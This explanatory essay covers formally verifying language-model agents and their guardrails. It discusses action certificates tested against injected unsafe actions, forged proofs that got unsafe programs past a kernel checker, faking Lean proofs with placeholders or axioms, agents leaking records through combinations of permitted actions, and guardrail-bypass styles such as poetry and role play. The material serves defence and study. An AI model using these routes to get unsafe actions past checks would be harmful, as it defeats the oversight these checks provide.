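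The fastest verifiers would have to record more than their results to produce proofs. Marabou's proofs follow its method of dividing cases and solving linear programs, while the fastest verifiers pass linear bounds through the network on graphics processors. Those bounds are also built from weighted sums of inequalities, so a checker could in principle verify them. But it would have to confirm every line that bounds a ReLU or another nonlinear function, for each of the many subproblems the verifier examines. Isac and colleagues expect this to be more complex than checking Marabou's proofs. Elboher and colleagues add that a verifier may have to turn off some optimisations while it produces proofs, which makes it slower.

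Vibecheck shows why independent checking could become more important. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that the agent wrote the code from their instructions. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, while the winner solved 3,164, and the organisers counted no incorrect results. That is good evidence that it usually works, but its "holds" answers received the same limited checks as those of the other tools. If each answer came with a proof, users would not have to review the code or trust the agent that wrote it.

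## Language-model agents that must justify each action

A language-model agent reads instructions in ordinary language and carries them out by calling tools, such as a program that deletes files or sends email. Nobody has proved that such an agent's network is safe. Early verifiers struggled with aircraft networks of 300 ReLUs, whereas large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Nobody can write a specification for "harmless" either, because whether a text is harmless depends on who reads it and what they do with it.

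Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a cryptographic system that proves which model produced a given reply. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a recipient can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing it takes about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as running the model normally. A customer could use the proof to confirm that a provider had not substituted a cheaper model, but the proof would be just as valid if the reply were harmful.

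Guarantees for agents therefore apply to the model's outputs. A program can inspect text or a tool call before it has any effect, without analysing the network that produced it.

### Masking forbidden tokens

To write each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A token mask sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The model then cannot output a forbidden token, whatever its weights are, much as a masking shield keeps a policy from choosing an unsafe action.

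The rule usually comes from a grammar. If the output must be a list of numbers in square brackets and the model has written "[3, 7", the mask allows another digit, a comma or the closing bracket, but not a letter. A token is acceptable only if the output can still be completed validly after it, so computing the mask requires checking possible continuations as well as the token itself.

Programming languages also have rules that a simple grammar cannot express, such as the rule that a function declared to return a number must not return text. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mask that enforces such rules for the language TypeScript. This is harder than enforcing a grammar because an unfinished expression can have the wrong type and still lead to the right one. Suppose a function must return a number and the model has written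 "return name", where "name" holds text. The mask must allow this, because the model may continue with ".length", which gives the number of characters, but it must stop the model from ending the statement there. The method therefore searches for the types that an unfinished expression could still reach.

On two standard sets of programming problems, the mask reduced compilation errors by more than half, including for models with over 30 billion parameters. More of the programs also worked correctly, though the mask does not guarantee this, because a function can have the right type and still give the wrong answer, for example by adding price and quantity instead of multiplying them.

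### How masking distorts the output

A mask can change which valid output is most likely. Suppose an agent handles loan applications, and the mask allows only the replies "approve" and "refuse". The model gives the token "app" a probability of 90% and "ref" 10%. Without the mask, after "app" it would write "application incomplete" 99% of the time and "approve" 1% of the time. After "ref" it always writes "refuse".

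The mask allows both tokens, since each can begin a valid reply. The model picks "app" 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it to finish the word as "approve". Without the mask, the model would write "approve" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "refuse" with probability 0.1, so "refuse" would account for 0.1/0.109, or about 92%, of its valid replies. With the mask, every reply has the required form, but the model approves nine loans out of ten.

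One remedy is to let the model write complete replies and discard the invalid ones. This preserves the valid replies' relative probabilities but takes about nine attempts per valid reply in this example, and far more when valid replies are rarer. Another is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would reach a valid ending after it. Computing that chance exactly requires following every possible continuation, so a practical method must estimate it. A simpler fix in this example is to add "application incomplete" to the allowed replies.

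### Checking an action before it happens

A grammar can require a delete command to include a file name, but whether the deletion is acceptable depends on the file. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes that the model should only suggest actions, while a small program with machine-checked rules decides whether they happen. The rules follow a pattern that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced for reasoning about programs. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before it, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards:

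1. The model proposes an action in a fixed format.
2. Lean checks that the action's precondition holds in the current state.
3. If it does, an executor carries out the action. Otherwise, the program blocks it and records the reason.
4. Lean checks that the resulting state satisfies the postcondition.

Suppose an agent tidying a folder proposes deleting old.log. The precondition could require that the file exists, lies inside the folder and is not on a list of protected files. The postcondition could require that old.log is gone and every other file is unchanged. If the agent next proposes archiving the remaining files, the postcondition of the deletion supplies facts that the precondition for archiving needs. Linking the steps this way produces a certificate for the whole sequence.

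Lean checks the proof against a description of the file system, so the software that reads the real files has to describe them correctly. If old.log is a link to a file elsewhere and the description omits this, the agent may delete the wrong file even with a valid proof.

Passing Lean's checks also doesn't guarantee that a certificate is valid, because users can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry" or add a new axiom, and either could be used to "prove" anything. Koomullil's method therefore lists everything a proof depends on and rejects placeholders and undeclared assumptions.

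Rules for single actions can fail to prevent harm that comes from a combination of actions. For example, an agent that may read customer records and send email could leak the records, even though each action is acceptable alone. To prevent this, the state description must include whether the agent has read a record, and the precondition for sending email must check it.

Part of the framework exists as working Lean code, including the action certificate and the axiom-free theorem that links certificates into a sequence. The code covers 22 types of certificate, but some of them rely on mathematical statements that Koomullil assumes without proof, or on a model's judgement of a text. The code also proves a theorem about how small changes to an input carry through a pipeline, but only for two stages, and the full version is only a design so far. The "Universal Assurance Card", a summary record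 meant to accompany each of the model's answers, is also only a design. The two case studies use made-up numbers to show how the card would look.

Koomullil tested the action certificates in a controlled file system by injecting unsafe actions. The Lean-checked program blocked 67% of them, while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28%. The program blocked none of the legitimate deletions and similar actions in the test, but its 67% block rate was well short of the 95% target Koomullil had set beforehand. Lean checked the preconditions correctly, but they lacked the clauses needed to exclude the remaining unsafe actions. The missing clauses were identifiable from the log.

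Checking is harder when the output is a claim in ordinary language. Another of Koomullil's certificates blocks an answer if too much of it contradicts the documents the system retrieved. For example, an answer might recommend a drug that the drug's label rules out for that patient. In a test on a public question-answering dataset, the certificate caught every injected contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of sound answers to catch them all. Lean proves that the program adds up the contradictions correctly, but not that the separate model identifies them correctly.

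### A bug in the checker

An attacker who finds a bug in the proof checker can get unsafe actions approved without changing the rules. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, such a bug can compromise the whole computer. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel. Before running one, the kernel's eBPF verifier tries to prove that it will finish and use memory safely.

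This verifier tracks values with intervals and similar simple bounds, so it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes n bytes to an 800-byte buffer, where n is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − n bytes directly after them. The second write always ends by byte 800, but the verifier bounds its start and length separately, each by [0, 800], so it allows for an end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program. Interval bounds fail on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for the same reason.

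An earlier system called BCF solved this problem with proof-carrying code. When the verifier cannot prove a program safe, the kernel generates the condition under which a violation would occur. An SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true) runs outside the kernel and looks for a proof that this condition is impossible. A checker inside the kernel then checks the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long.

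Nobody had proved the checker correct, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in its roughly 5,000 lines of code. Some of its algebraic rules were false, it accepted some proof steps without checking them, and some errors let the kernel access memory out of bounds. Cai and colleagues forged certificates that made the kernel accept unsafe programs.

Their replacement, Keel, accepts the same kind of certificate. They wrote the checker in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the violation is impossible. Because the kernel cannot run Lean, they then wrote a second version in a restricted form of C and proved that it follows the first, never misuses memory and runs in time proportional to its input size. Keel stores its algebraic rules in a table, so a developer who adds a rule has to prove only that rule. On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted everything the old checker accepted,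 plus 16 valid ones that the old checker rejected. It was also 1.3 times as fast overall.

Keel's trusted base still includes the C compiler and the eBPF verifier, which builds the condition that the certificate must refute. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers recently found a new bug in this verifier. If such a bug produced the wrong condition, Keel would correctly check a proof of the wrong statement.

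### A language model that proposes certificates

Keel would check an agent's eBPF program the same way it would check a person's. A language model can also help write the certificate itself. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes a formula intended to prove a physical system safe or stable, along with a control policy if the system needs one. The software turns the proposal into conditions to prove, such as the barrier conditions described earlier. It first tests them at sampled states, which quickly eliminates many bad proposals, then sends each remaining condition to an SMT solver or to Lean, where a language model tries to write the proof. When a proposal fails, the first model receives the counterexample or error message and tries again.

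One example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The model generated a policy and the function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Four conditions remained to be proved: the policy stays within its limits, W is not negative at any starting state, W is negative throughout the unsafe disc, and W increases over time wherever it is zero, which keeps the system inside the circle.

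SMT solvers proved the first three conditions. The fourth involves a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The language model then tried to prove it in Lean. Its first two attempts failed, one because it used a theorem name that doesn't exist. The third succeeded by showing that W rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. The model can write only the proof, so it cannot make the task easier by weakening the statement.

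LLM2Cert found verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, compared with about 63 when the model had a single attempt and no feedback. For 22 of the 81, SMT solvers alone could not complete the proof. The results are not all equally trustworthy, because Lean checks every step of the proofs it accepts, while LLM2Cert accepts an SMT solver's verdict without a proof. BCF and Keel require the solver to supply one.

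### What a proof now costs

Until recently, proving a large program correct took experts years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that the work took about three person-years for CompCert, a verified compiler, and about 20 for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel whose proof runs to 200,000 lines.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger set of proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude turned these tests into specifications covering 239 entry points, the places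 where a test feeds data into a library. It then wrote about 180 million lines of proof, which the proof assistant Rocq checked. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Nobody could review that much text, but a user needs to review only the statement each proof establishes.

The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

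According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs cover only single-threaded programs with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and servers use other processors, and a proof about machine code for one processor does not apply to code compiled for another.

The proofs show only that a program finishes without crashing or misusing memory. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would meet that requirement. Because the same property makes sense for almost any library, Anthropic and Theorem did not have to work out what each library is supposed to do. Agent designers rarely have a ready-made specification like this.

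Mathematics provides similar evidence of how much computation proofs require. Anthropic reports that a team of agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in just under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens. Checking such long proofs is also practical. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community took about a day to verify a 17-million-line proof. It used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false result. It also ran the checks on a copy of the proof that contained no executable code, a sensible precaution when a language model has written the files.

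### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a general version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want powerful AI systems to come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a similar proposal in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that it would soon be feasible and that no other path guarantees control over AI systems as capable as people.

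The braking rule for cars already has these three parts: the equations of motion, the requirement not to hit anything and the proof in KeYmaera X. Koomullil's controlled file system has them too. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to cover systems whose effects are much harder to describe. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme with Dalrymple as director, to develop the idea. The original plan was to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would use world models and proofs to control what other AI systems could do.

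Making proofs easier to produce helps with the verifier, but someone still has to write the specification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, makes this point about ordinary software, where designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program. An experiment described by Help Net Security shows how much it helps to state the rules. Anthropic asked a model to find 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the code was supposed to follow. When the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found eight of the bugs if it had to infer the rules and all 21 if the researchers supplied them.

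A designer can state some of an agent's rules exactly, such as a spending limit, a list of permitted recipients or a ban on deleting certain files. No such exact formula exists for "do not mislead the customer". A language model could propose one, but a person would then have to judge whether it captures what the rule is meant to forbid.

World models are most accurate for events inside a computer, where people designed the rules. The effect of an agent's email, however, depends on what the reader does. If the model allows for every possible response, almost any email might lead to harm, so the verifier would block nearly all of them, as a shield with a very coarse model does. If the model assumes a particular kind of reader, the verifier would allow more emails, but the guarantee would hold only for readers of that kind. A limit on the probability of harm also depends on assumptions about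 readers, because the probabilities come from the model.

### Can any set of guardrails be defeated?

Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), raises a more general objection in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. He extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable prompts, and concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. In June 2026, NIST presented this result as a mathematical proof.

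The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So if a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search all forbidden prompts and possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to store, or about 20 bits if n is a million. For large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that, according to the proof, no program that short can output. This contradiction means the checker can never verify such a proof, even though the statement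 is often true.

The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail blocks it, so Vassilev's conclusion does not follow. A guardrail that blocks every prompt cannot prove such statements either, but no prompt gets past it.

His practical advice does not depend on the theorem. Filters that interpret language are easy to mislead, and he lists attacks that use poetry, role play or words drawn with keyboard characters. Some requests are also ambiguous. Someone who asks how people break bank encryption may be a historian, a student or a thief. NIST therefore recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and plan to recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

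Vassilev's list of guardrails includes controls on actions, such as safety interlocks and approval procedures, so he seems to intend the argument to cover action certificates. But incompleteness affects action certificates differently. A program that permits an action only when it has a proof of safety will block safe actions whose safety is unprovable, which makes the agent less useful but causes no violation. Such a program also doesn't need to recognise an adversarial prompt. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the executor will not delete a protected file unless the trusted base contains an error.

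The same reasoning applies to agents that write their own programs. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will misuse memory. The Linux kernel avoids this problem by accepting a program only if its verifier or a certificate shows that it is safe.

Attackers can still look for harmful actions that the specification permits, like those that got through in Koomullil's test, so NIST's advice to keep searching for weaknesses applies to specifications as well as filters. Repairs to a specification should last longer, because a new clause in a precondition blocks every action that violates it, however the attacker worded the request, whereas a filter trained to recognise one wording may miss the next.
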